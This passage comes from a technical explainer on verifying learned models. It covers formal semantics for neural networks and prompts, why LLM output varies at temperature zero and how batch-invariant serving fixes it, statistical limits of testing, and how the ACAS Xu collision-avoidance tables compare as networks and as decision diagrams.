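Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, another proof assistant. Agda checks that the syntax, typing rules and semantics fit together, which rules out ambiguities that are hard to notice in prose. This gives people a precise statement to prove about a verifier, but it does not show that any existing verifier is correct. In their May 2026 paper, Roy and colleagues announce that the 2026 international competition for neural network verifiers will use benchmarks in the new language.

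#### Safe ONNX

A working group called Safe ONNX, or SONNX, began in 2024 and plans a "profile" of ONNX for safety-critical uses. The profile would be a restricted version of ONNX with a precise meaning for every operator it allows. The group's members include Airbus, Thales, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the software company Critical Software.

The files published with *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a paper submitted to a 2026 symposium on AI verification, show how the researchers specify and implement a subset of the operators. For each operator, they first write an informal specification in words, mathematics and examples, and then two formal specifications in Why3, a tool for program proof. The abstract specification defines the mathematical result. The concrete one describes a step-by-step computation on arrays laid out as in C, and the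 researchers prove that it gives the result the abstract one requires. Why3 then generates C code from the concrete specification.

Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes a second paper, which does the same for whole graphs. Its abstract semantics is non-deterministic, and the researchers prove that their concrete implementation is deterministic and agrees with it. They intend the verified code mainly as a reference. Engineers can run an optimised implementation on the same inputs and compare the results, so the verified code need not be fast.

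The group does not seem to have released the profile yet. Roy and colleagues wrote in May that it had announced no release date, and Critical Software still describes its members as helping to define the profile. Jenn's *SONNX*, a talk at the 2026 DATE conference, presented "initial results". ONNX therefore still lacks an official formal semantics. But people can write the missing documentation without changing how networks learn, and the definitions by George and colleagues and the Why3 specifications already supply some of it.

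### Weights and intermediate values

A formal semantics for every operator would still not explain how the numbers inside a network relate to its task. In the hospital alarm, which sounds when `temp > 38`, that relation is clear. The number 38 is the temperature above which the ward wants a warning, and doctors can discuss it in those terms. The only effect of changing it to 39 is that the alarm no longer sounds for stored temperatures above 38 and up to 39.

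Suppose that Urban's network controlled the alarm, with a and b as scaled readings of temperature and pulse, and that someone changed the weight 0.99 to 1.09. The semantics determines the effect exactly. For positive b, the outputs change if and only if 1.09b − 0.31a is greater than 0.63. When both inputs are 1, v rises from −0.4216 to −0.3648. When a is 2 and b is 0.5, nothing changes. But no medical rule corresponds to the old weight or the new one, so a doctor could judge the edit only by its effect on the outputs. With millions of weights, even the set of inputs whose outputs change would be hard to describe.

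Programmers generally choose a quantity because of what it means in the task, while training adjusts a weight because doing so reduces an error. The contrast has exceptions, though. In the learned clamp, −10 is plainly the threshold, because the network is tiny and we know what it is for. Researchers also try to recover meanings from the weights of larger networks. And one edit to a program with thousands of interacting rules can have effects that its author did not foresee.

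The inputs and outputs of a network often do have such meanings. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a set of test problems based on a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The network takes five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft and the angles and speeds of the two, and returns one of five pieces of advice. Engineers could therefore write a requirement such as "if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, never advise that there is no conflict". They then had to translate it into ranges for the five inputs and a condition on the outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between the terms of a problem and the numbers a network works on.

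VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows queries about values inside a network. A user can name an intermediate value Z and assert that Z is at least 0.5. The assertion has an exact mathematical meaning, but the name does not connect Z to anything in the task.

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, examine what such a connection would add. They consider systems in which a neural network turns raw data into symbols and a hand-written program processes them. In their main example, the system receives pictures of two handwritten digits. The network outputs two digits, a and b, and the program computes a + b. The training data give the correct sum for each pair of pictures but not the individual digits.

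Say that the pictures show 3 and 5. If the network outputs 3 and 5, the program returns 8. If it outputs 4 and 4, the program also returns 8. Bembenek and Murray call the system output correct in both cases but symbol correct only in the first. To define this, they assume a function α that gives the true symbols for every input. If f is the network, g converts its numbers into symbols, p is the program and o(x) is the right answer for the input x, then

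- the system is output correct on x if p(g(f(x))) = o(x);
- it is symbol correct on x if g(f(x)) = α(x).

If the program itself is right, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness. The reverse does not hold, as 4 + 4 shows.

With symbol correctness, the intermediate digits explain the answer. For pictures of 3 and 5, "4 + 4 = 8" gives the right sum but a false explanation. Symbol correctness also makes the network reusable. If an engineer replaces addition with subtraction, the correct symbols give 3 − 5 = −2, but the wrong ones give 4 − 4 = 0.

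It also extends what a proof about the program covers. Since neither digit is negative, a + b is at least as large as both a and b. If the symbols are correct, the answer is therefore at least as large as either handwritten digit. Otherwise the proof covers only the digits that the network output. For example, if the network classifies pictures of 9 and 1 as 2 and 1, the program returns 3, which is smaller than the handwritten 9, although the theorem about a and b still holds.

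Bembenek and Murray prove that, in general, training on final answers alone cannot guarantee symbol correctness, however good the data or the network. Suppose the pictures show bits instead of digits, and the program computes exclusive or, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. A network that always reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 gets every final answer right and every symbol wrong, so the training data cannot distinguish it from a network that reads the bits correctly. The result assumes that the network gets no information about the true symbols from another source, such as earlier training on labelled digits.

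They call exclusive or an extreme case, and addition is more favourable. If the network handles each picture separately and every sum is right, two copies of the same picture of a 3 must add up to 6, so the network must output 3 for that picture. The structure of the program can therefore sometimes force the intended meaning, but this argument requires correct sums for all such pairs, not only those in the training data.

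No verifier could prove symbol correctness for all possible pictures from the network's semantics alone, because the function α depends on what people count as a handwritten 3, which nobody has defined mathematically. Learned models generally lack stated meanings for their inner parts, but a formal semantics would not supply them. Even in a hand-written program, those meanings come from the programmer's names, comments and knowledge of the task.

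### Prompts

The learned clamp takes numbers as input, while a language model takes mostly sentences. Suppose one person writes the clamp as a program, and another asks a language model to "cap the readings at 10". Given the readings 7 and 13, the program returns 7 and 10. The request could mean the same thing, or it could mean that readings above 10 are faulty and should be removed, which leaves only 7. Two fluent English speakers may disagree about which is meant, and no document defines the correct meaning.

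*Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that, in practice, if a Java program's behaviour violates the language specification, the Java tools have a bug that someone can fix. There may be no such bug when a language model returns code that its user did not want, because nothing defined what the prompt required.

The essay describes two difficulties with giving prompts a formal semantics. An exact prompt language would be a programming language, so users would be back to writing code by hand. And the model might still not follow the semantics, so a separate tool would have to check its output.

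Whether a prompt has a formal meaning is a separate question from whether the network's arithmetic does. A prompt has a definite effect, because the model's weights fix the probabilities that follow from it, but it has no meaning independent of the model against which someone could judge the answer. A request to a human programmer also lacks such a meaning, and the usual remedy is to turn the request into a specification before relying on the result.

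The lack of a formal semantics for prompts is also a matter of degree. Since Richard Montague's work around 1970, linguists have written formal semantics for fragments of English, though not for everything people type into a chatbot. Part of a prompt can also have an exact meaning. For example, the C standard governs the meaning of the C function in the Trail of Bits translation test. A network that takes only measurements, as in ACAS Xu, has no prompts and so avoids this problem.

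### A more exact thesis

The original thesis was that learned models cannot be verified because they have no formal semantics. Critical Software agrees that without rigorous formal semantics "there can be no verification, no certification". But the company and its partners respond by writing the missing definitions, which would be pointless if learned models could not have them.

A trained network has a formal semantics as arithmetic, so people can in principle prove any true statement about it that they can express in terms of its numbers. Training does not provide a specification, a meaning for the network's intermediate values or, in a language model, a meaning for its prompts. Anyone who wants to prove something about the task has to supply these and check that the file they verify computes the same function as the deployed system.

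In this version, symbolic algorithms keep an advantage, but a smaller one. They too need a separate specification, and a proof about them can also fail to apply if a sensor slips. But programmers usually write them in the task's own terms, such as a temperature above 38, so the code and the requirement use the same terms. A learned function uses such terms mainly at its inputs and outputs, and a network that takes raw pictures may use them only at its outputs.

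## Why does repeatable output not make a model verifiable?

Verifying a model means checking it against a specification, and a model can repeat its outputs exactly while violating it. The learned clamp, y = x − 0.99 · ReLU(x − 10), is an example. Suppose the specification requires y to be within 0.1 of the smaller of x and 10. An engineer tests the network on inputs from 0 to 20. The output is exactly right up to x = 10, and above that the error is 0.01 × (x − 10), which reaches 0.1 only at x = 20, so every test passes. The engineer repeats the tests the next day and gets identical outputs, so every test passes again. But for x = 1,010 the network returns 20 every time instead of 10.

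### Four combinations

Some repeatable systems have a proof that their outputs are acceptable and some do not, and the same is true of systems that are not repeatable.

| | Same output every time | Output can vary |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof covers every input** | CompCert, the verified compiler | Quicksort with random pivots; a correct compiler that picks registers at random |
| **No such proof** | A language model at temperature zero, with its arithmetic held fixed | A language model that picks words at random |

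Quicksort, which Hoare published in 1961, sorts a list by choosing one element as the pivot. To sort people by age, it moves everyone younger than the pivot in front of it and everyone else behind it, then sorts each part the same way. Suppose Ann and Bob are both 30 and Cy is 25. If the program picks its pivots at random, Cy always comes first, but Ann and Bob can come out in either order. The proof that the result is sorted is by induction on the length of the list. A list of one person is already sorted. In a longer list, everyone in front of the pivot is younger and everyone behind it is at least as old, and the program sorts both parts correctly because they are shorter lists. The proof does not depend on how the program chooses the pivot, so it covers every choice.

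Dijkstra's 1975 article on weakest preconditions, *Guarded Commands, Nondeterminacy and Formal Derivation of Programs*, also gave programs of this kind an exact semantics. Each command has a guard, a condition that must be true before the command may run. If several guards are true, the machine may choose any of their commands. Here is an odd clamp in his notation:

```
if x > 10 → y := 10
[] x > 10 → y := 9
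[] x ≤ 10 → y := x
fi
```

For x = 13 the result is 10 or 9, and nothing in the program settles which. The weakest precondition requires that at least one guard be true and that every command with a true guard lead to the goal. For the goal y ≤ 10 it is

(x > 10 or x ≤ 10) and (x > 10 ⇒ 10 ≤ 10) and (x > 10 ⇒ 9 ≤ 10) and (x ≤ 10 ⇒ x ≤ 10)

This is true for every integer, so the program provably has the property even though its output varies. With the stricter goal y = min(x, 10), the third part becomes x > 10 ⇒ 9 = 10, which is false for every x above 10. If a specification allows only one output for each input, any program that provably meets it is repeatable. But a repeatable program does not always provably meet such a specification, as the learned clamp shows.

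The two language models in the table can be the same model with different settings. The probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) come from the model's scores y and a number T, the temperature:

P(token i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

If two tokens have scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers describes a language model as a family of probability distributions over outputs, one for each prompt. At temperature zero the family reduces, at least approximately, to an ordinary function from prompts to texts.

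Random choice can also be repeatable. Computers usually produce random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed gives the same choices. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Isaac Vando asked a small Llama model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot. The story was the same on two runs at temperature zero, and also at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, but it changed without a seed. These settings move the model between the columns of the table, but it stays in the bottom row.

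### Is determinism irrelevant?

Trail of Bits says determinism is the distinction people miss when they compare language models with compilers. It describes a compiler's contract as determinism and semantic preservation. Vando also rejects the comparison, but calls determinism "completely irrelevant" to it. He imagines a compiler that picks processor registers at random. It would produce a different binary nearly every time, but each would still do what the source code prescribes.

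CompCert comes close to this thought experiment. An unverified routine chooses the registers, and a checker that has been proved correct examines the result. Even if the routine chose at random, the checker would reject any choice that changed the program's meaning.

The examples from Trail of Bits mostly support Vando. In the C-to-Python translation test, the three models agreed exactly, but the meaning still changed. The company's essay also describes a crash in Vendetect, its tool for detecting copied code. A developer asked the language model Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but the tool's output was empty. The real cause was two file names that differed only in capitalisation, on a computer that ignores the difference. Proposing the same rewrite on every run would still have broken the tool.

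Determinism matters when people rely on inspection or tests instead of a proof. Suppose a team keeps only a prompt and has a model generate the program again before each release. Reviewers approve Monday's program, but on Tuesday the model writes a different one, and the review no longer applies. Trail of Bits notes that a model update can cause such a change even at temperature zero. Vando's random compiler avoids the problem only because its correctness does not depend on anyone inspecting a particular binary. The team could also avoid it by saving Monday's program. Vando is therefore right about proof, but calling determinism "completely irrelevant" goes too far for generated code, where inspection and tests are often the only evidence.

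### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Hosted language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running each set ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions, and never produced the same text all ten times.

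The study also reports a much larger gap, of about 70 points, between two scores that combine the answers from ten runs. The higher score counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the lower score only if all ten did. For the model Mixtral on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%. They should not be read as the scores of two individual runs.

#### Rounding

The variation starts with rounding. For real numbers, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), a property called associativity. Floating-point addition lacks it, because the computer rounds after each step. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has no number between 1 and 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

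- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds to 1.

Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know". Once the runs choose different tokens, each continues from its own text, so the rest of their outputs can differ greatly.

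#### Batch size

Rounding makes the order of addition matter, and Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in that order to the timing of the many calculations that a graphics processor (GPU) runs in parallel. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted that explanation and disputed it. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result each time. It found that the calculations a language model uses to produce text normally do not depend on which processor finishes first.

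According to the lab, the order depends on the batch size. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and GPU routines divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a routine that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two processing units. If one request is waiting, the routine splits the sum between the units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests are waiting, each unit handles whole requests and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The rounding may differ even though the user's numbers are the same.

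The server therefore returns the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests. But a user controls only one request and cannot see the others, which act like a hidden input, so repeating the same request may produce a different output.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines with ones that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. Both birthplaces are correct, so on this point the change made the responses more consistent but not more accurate.

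A model's text can also vary while its quality stays steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements. Users cannot set GPT-5's temperature, and the test cases could differ between runs, but the success rate was close to 96% each time.

### Fixes and their costs

More precise arithmetic makes differences in output rarer. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With bfloat16, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both figures were zero on this test and small on the other tests. But 32-bit arithmetic still rounds, so it doesn't guarantee identical output.

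Guaranteeing repeatable output requires control over the order of the arithmetic. Batch-invariant routines use the same order for every batch size, and they are slower because they cannot adapt to the amount of work. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its default settings, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

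*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured the batch-invariant mode of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models. Across the paper's workloads, this mode generated 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode. A single user who needed repeatable output could also slow everyone else down. With 11 requests in progress, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed repeatable output, because all of them then had to use the slower routines.

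The LLM-42 system generates tokens by the fast method, then checks them by recomputing a fixed number at a time. It adds dummy tokens if there are too few, so the arithmetic is always done in the same order. The system keeps the tokens that match, discards everything after the first mismatch and continues from the checked result. Only requests that need repeatable output are checked. In the test where one of 11 requests needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% below the normal speed.

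Other teams have reduced the slowdown in different ways. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and then fill every batch up to the same size, which gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant routines. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the batch-invariant routines for its own model have "minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast routines that are already batch-invariant and stops the server from choosing among them according to the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal mode, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. It needs tuning for each kind of workload, and its guarantee holds only while the chosen settings stay fixed. These systems' guarantees generally do not extend to different hardware or software versions.

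Repeatability can itself be specified and proved. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define it for a language-model server. If two requests have the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices, the tokens must be the same and the scores must agree to the last bit at every position that both answers reach. They tested four configurations of existing repeatable modes against this definition on a small Gemma model, and all four failed some tests. They then built a server and proved that it meets the definition, with about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of code in its main part. The proof assumes that certain components work correctly, including the GPU and the compiler for its routines.

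Qin and colleagues say that this does not prove the server correct. A server that ignored its model and always returned zeros would also satisfy the definition.

### How much can tests establish?

If nobody can write a proof, engineers may try to bound the failure rate by testing. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen input makes the system fail. A repeatable system can have such a probability, because the randomness lies in the choice of input. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p for which this chance is only 5%, set

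(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n random tests all pass, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests, the bound is one in 1,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of 3,000 tests would happen less than 5% of the time.

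Suppose a continuously running system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/r. Aviation authorities aim for a rate of about one in a billion per hour for catastrophic failures. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 342 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used calculations of this kind to argue that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software.

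The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent random draws from the same distribution of inputs that the system will meet in use.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The system does not change between testing and use.
- No test fails. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The first assumption can be false for the learned clamp. Suppose 3,000 random inputs between 0 and 20 all pass, but in use one reading in 100 is above 20. The network gives an unacceptable answer for every such reading, so its real failure rate is 1%, ten times the bound. More tests between 0 and 20 would lower the calculated bound without revealing the fault.

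Repeating a test on a repeatable system does not help. If an engineer runs 30 random inputs 100 times each, the 3,000 passes count as 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. If the system's output varied, the extra runs would show how often it fails on those 30 inputs.

### The uses of repeatability

If a model's output is repeatable and a company records the prompt, seed, model version and settings, an investigator can reproduce a harmful answer and study how it arose. On a server whose output depends on traffic, the same prompt may never produce that answer again. Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the tasks that need exact reproduction.

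Repeatable output also simplifies regression testing, in which engineers compare a system's outputs before and after a change. If someone changes the weight 0.99 in the learned clamp to 0.995, the output for x = 13 moves from 10.03 to 10.015, and the edit must be the cause. If the output varied between runs, the engineers would need many runs to separate the effect of the edit from that variation.

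Repeatable output also has drawbacks. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, a commentary on the work at Thinking Machines Lab, points out that users are more likely to notice a mistake if the answer changes from run to run, while a wrong answer that stays the same can look authoritative. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards every time is also more useful to an attacker than one that works only occasionally.

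When a model has few possible inputs and its output is repeatable, testing every input can prove a claim about its behaviour. Suppose a sensor sends the learned clamp only whole numbers from 0 to 20. Then 21 runs show that every output is within 0.1 of the right one, provided that the deployed system performs the same arithmetic as the tested one. This method, called verification by enumeration, requires no knowledge of the network's weights. It does require repeatability, because one run per input is enough only if the system will return the same output next time. If the sensor can also send 21, one more run finds an error of 0.11, which exceeds the 0.1 limit.

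Programs soon have too many possible inputs to check them all. At a million runs per second, a program with one 32-bit input takes about 72 minutes to check completely, while one with two such inputs takes more than 580,000 years. Checking every input can work for aircraft advisories if the system accepts only a limited set of rounded measurements, but not for a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

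## What changes when one decision rule is stored as a table, a decision diagram and a neural network?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers and researchers have stored its rule for horizontal manoeuvres as large tables, decision diagrams and small neural networks. Each form denotes a function from the positions and speeds of two aircraft to a piece of advice. The diagrams match the tables exactly at every point of the tables' grid, but the networks only approximate them.

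### The tables

The system gives new advice every second. It has seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

There are five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no manoeuvre, weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3 degrees per second.

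ACAS-Xu has one table for each previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid with 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings and 12 values for each of the two speeds. Each table therefore covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states. It stores a score for each of the five advisories in every state, and the system picks the advisory with the best score. Real measurements rarely fall on the grid, so the system uses the nearest grid point.

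The developers compute the scores before any flight. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule for updating the scores, which a computer applies again and again until they settle:

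Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward or penalty. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all next states, the maximum is over the advisories available in each one, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a near collision scores −1,000 points and a turn advisory scores −1. In some state, the chance of a near collision is 0.2% without a turn and 0.01% with one. Ignoring the discount, "clear of conflict" scores −2 and the turn scores −1 − 0.1 = −1.1, so the table selects the turn. If the chance without a turn is 0.05%, "clear of conflict" scores −0.5 and the table selects it instead. Because the scores balance near collisions against needless alerts, the table's advice may leave a small risk even when every score is correct.

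Memory is the main obstacle to using the tables. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original computation produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. Removing states where the scores change smoothly made this 180 times smaller, but more than 2 GB remained. They estimate that older certified aircraft computers would need a version smaller than 120 MB.

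### Forty-five small networks

Julian and his co-authors divided the table by its nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and trained a network on each of the 45 parts. Each network in the public version has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, one for each score. Its 13,305 weights and constants take up about 53 KB, or 2.4 MB for all 45 networks.

A small error in a score can change the advice. Suppose the table gives clear of conflict −1.0 and weak left −1.2, while the network gives −1.15 and −1.05. Each of the network's scores is off by only 0.15, but the network advises a turn and the table doesn't. The researchers therefore increased the training penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. In an experiment with one large network, this raised agreement with the table's turn advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%.

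Julian and colleagues also simulated 10 million encounters. The probability of a near collision was 0.01472% with the table and 0.01451% with the final 45 networks. If every encounter counted equally, those rates correspond to 1,472 and 1,451 near collisions, a difference that could well be due to chance. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. The researchers suggest that a network can sometimes do better than its table because it varies smoothly between grid points.

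Boniol and colleagues compared five of the public networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the table entry is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. A single average can hide this difference. If 95% of states needed no turn, a network that matched the table on 98% of those and 58% of the others would still match it on 96% of all states.

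However, the networks and the tables in this comparison almost certainly come from different versions of ACAS Xu. Julian and Kochenderfer describe the public networks as prototypes trained on "an early version" of the table. The table of Julian and colleagues had 120 million states in total and nine values of τ, while the five tables of Boniol and colleagues have 449 million states and ten values of τ. Boniol and colleagues cite a December 2020 standard for their grid, and that standard is newer than the networks. They do not say which tables the networks learned from.

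The figures of 57% to 70% may therefore reflect both network errors and later changes to the tables. Each of the five networks also covers only one value of τ, and Boniol and colleagues do not state whether they compared each network only with table entries for its value. The 90–94% from the earlier experiment comes from a comparison with the right table, but for a much larger network. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the original training data is hard to obtain. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports that the data's owners declined a request for it for regulatory reasons.

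### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a function as a chart of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a simple system advises a turn if the intruder is near and is also either ahead or closing. A table for this rule has eight rows, one for each combination of answers. A diagram needs only three questions:

```
ahead?      yes: go to near?      no: go to closing?
closing?    yes: go to near?      no: clear
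near?       yes: turn             no: clear
```

A full tree would have one question at the first level, two at the second and four at the third. The diagram is smaller because it merges identical parts, such as the two routes that lead to `near?`, and leaves out any question whose answer makes no difference. The order of the questions also affects its size. If `near?` comes second and `closing?` third, the diagram needs four questions, because `near?` leads to different places depending on the first answer.

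Once the order is fixed, every function has exactly one reduced diagram, so an engineer can tell whether two versions of a rule are equivalent by checking whether their diagrams are identical.

Diagrams can also be combined with "and", "or" and "not", which makes proofs simple. Joining "the advice is to turn" and "the intruder is not near" with "and" gives an empty diagram, because no combination of answers satisfies both. This proves that the system never advises a turn for an intruder that is not near. The same method can test the claim that the system always advises a turn for a near intruder. Joining "the intruder is near" and "the advice is not to turn" leaves one counterexample, an intruder that is near but neither ahead nor closing.

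#### The encoding of ACAS Xu

Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each input and encode the numbers in bits. τ and the two speeds take four bits each, and the distance and the two angles take six each, so a state takes 30 bits. The encoding is a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. For example, going from 3 to 4 changes 010 to 110, whereas ordinary binary would flip all three bits, from 011 to 100. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so the Gray code helps the diagram merge them.

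For each table they build five diagrams, one per advisory, each of which returns true only for the states with that advisory. They then check that no two diagrams return true for the same state and that the five cover every state, which proves that each state has exactly one advisory. They can therefore discard the largest diagram, since any state for which the other four return false must have the remaining advisory.

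Software then searches for a better order of the 30 bits. For the table whose previous advisory is a strong right, this reduced the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. The bits for τ ended up last. Boniol and colleagues take this as a sign that τ has little influence on the advice and that dividing the networks by τ may have been a poor choice.

Finally, they turn the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C and verify the program by enumeration, running it on every table entry. Because this tests the compiled program, it would also catch any compiler error that changed an advisory.

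#### Size and speed

The compiled diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for a table. The table is larger partly because it stores five scores for every state, while a diagram stores only the advisory. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table of advisories alone would take about 94 MB, or roughly one byte per state. The diagrams are still 34 to 52 times smaller than this reduced table.

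| For one previous advisory | Table | Networks | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 944 MB | About 0.5 MB | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |
| Same advice as the table at grid points | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Scores | Stored | Approximated | Dropped |
| Inputs between grid points | Rounded | Used as they are | Rounded |

On a desktop computer, the diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average, a network 1.58 and the table 123. On four small embedded boards, the diagram averaged 3 to 7 microseconds and the networks 72 to 514. All these times are far below the one second available. The exact ratios may be unreliable, because the shortest reported time for a network on the desktop is 0.009 microseconds, which is too short for an ordinary processor core to do the network's 13,000 multiplications.

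#### Properties of the tables

Boniol and colleagues also checked ten properties that Guy Katz and colleagues had written for the networks to test Reluplex, an early verifier. Six properties hold in every table to which they apply. The other four fail in two or three tables, and in each case the diagram gave a counterexample that also violates the property in the original table.

The evidence that the networks and tables conflict is weaker than Boniol and colleagues suggest. They conclude that four properties proved for some of the networks are false for the tables. One of these properties requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues tested it only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and the table for that case satisfies it. Two others were originally about the score of "clear of conflict". The diagrams do not store scores,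 and Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they restated these properties.

They present the diagrams as far more practical to check than the tables, though a program can also check a property by reading all 90 million entries of a table, much as they did to validate their C code. The diagrams' clearer advantage is that an engineer can check the same small diagram that the aircraft uses. Diagrams also make it easy to state relations between inputs, such as "the intruder is no faster than the drone", which many network verifiers cannot accept directly.

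#### What the diagrams leave out

ACAS Xu uses the scores to find the best advisory, but it can also add them up when there are two intruders. Suppose a left turn scores −1 and a right turn −2 for the first intruder, while for the second they score −9 and −3. The totals are −10 for left and −5 for right, so the system should advise a right turn. A diagram would return only "left" for the first intruder and "right" for the second, without showing how much each choice matters. Boniol and colleagues say that their diagrams therefore cannot handle several intruders, and that storing the scores would need about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

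The same loss can matter with one intruder. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu allows for imprecise sensors by considering several possible states, weighting each state's scores by its probability and adding them. The diagrams are an exact replacement only when the system looks up a single state.

### Rounding the inputs of a network

A network accepts any real numbers, including the infinitely many states between grid points. Jia and Rinard use input quantisation, which rounds the inputs to a grid before they reach the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a verifier can check them all.

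They could not use the original data, so they trained two networks on a modified open-source system. Its grid has 860,672 states for each network. Running the smaller network on every state took 0.38 seconds, and running the larger one took 0.87 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the unrounded network, took 171 seconds to check a single property of the larger one. Enumeration also avoids mistakes about floating-point rounding if the test uses the same arithmetic as the deployed system.

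Checking only the grid points inside a property's range can miss cases at its edges, because the system rounds its inputs to the grid. Suppose the grid contains distances of 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and a property covers distances from 7,500 feet upwards. The property covers an intruder at 7,600 feet, but the system rounds that distance to 7,000, which is outside the range. Jia and Rinard therefore round every input that the property covers and check all the resulting grid points. Boniol and colleagues describe their results only for the states in the table, so applying them to measured positions would require the same extra step.

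Quantisation works here because the network has only five inputs. But it removes the smooth behaviour between grid points that may have helped the networks in simulation.

### Safety Nets

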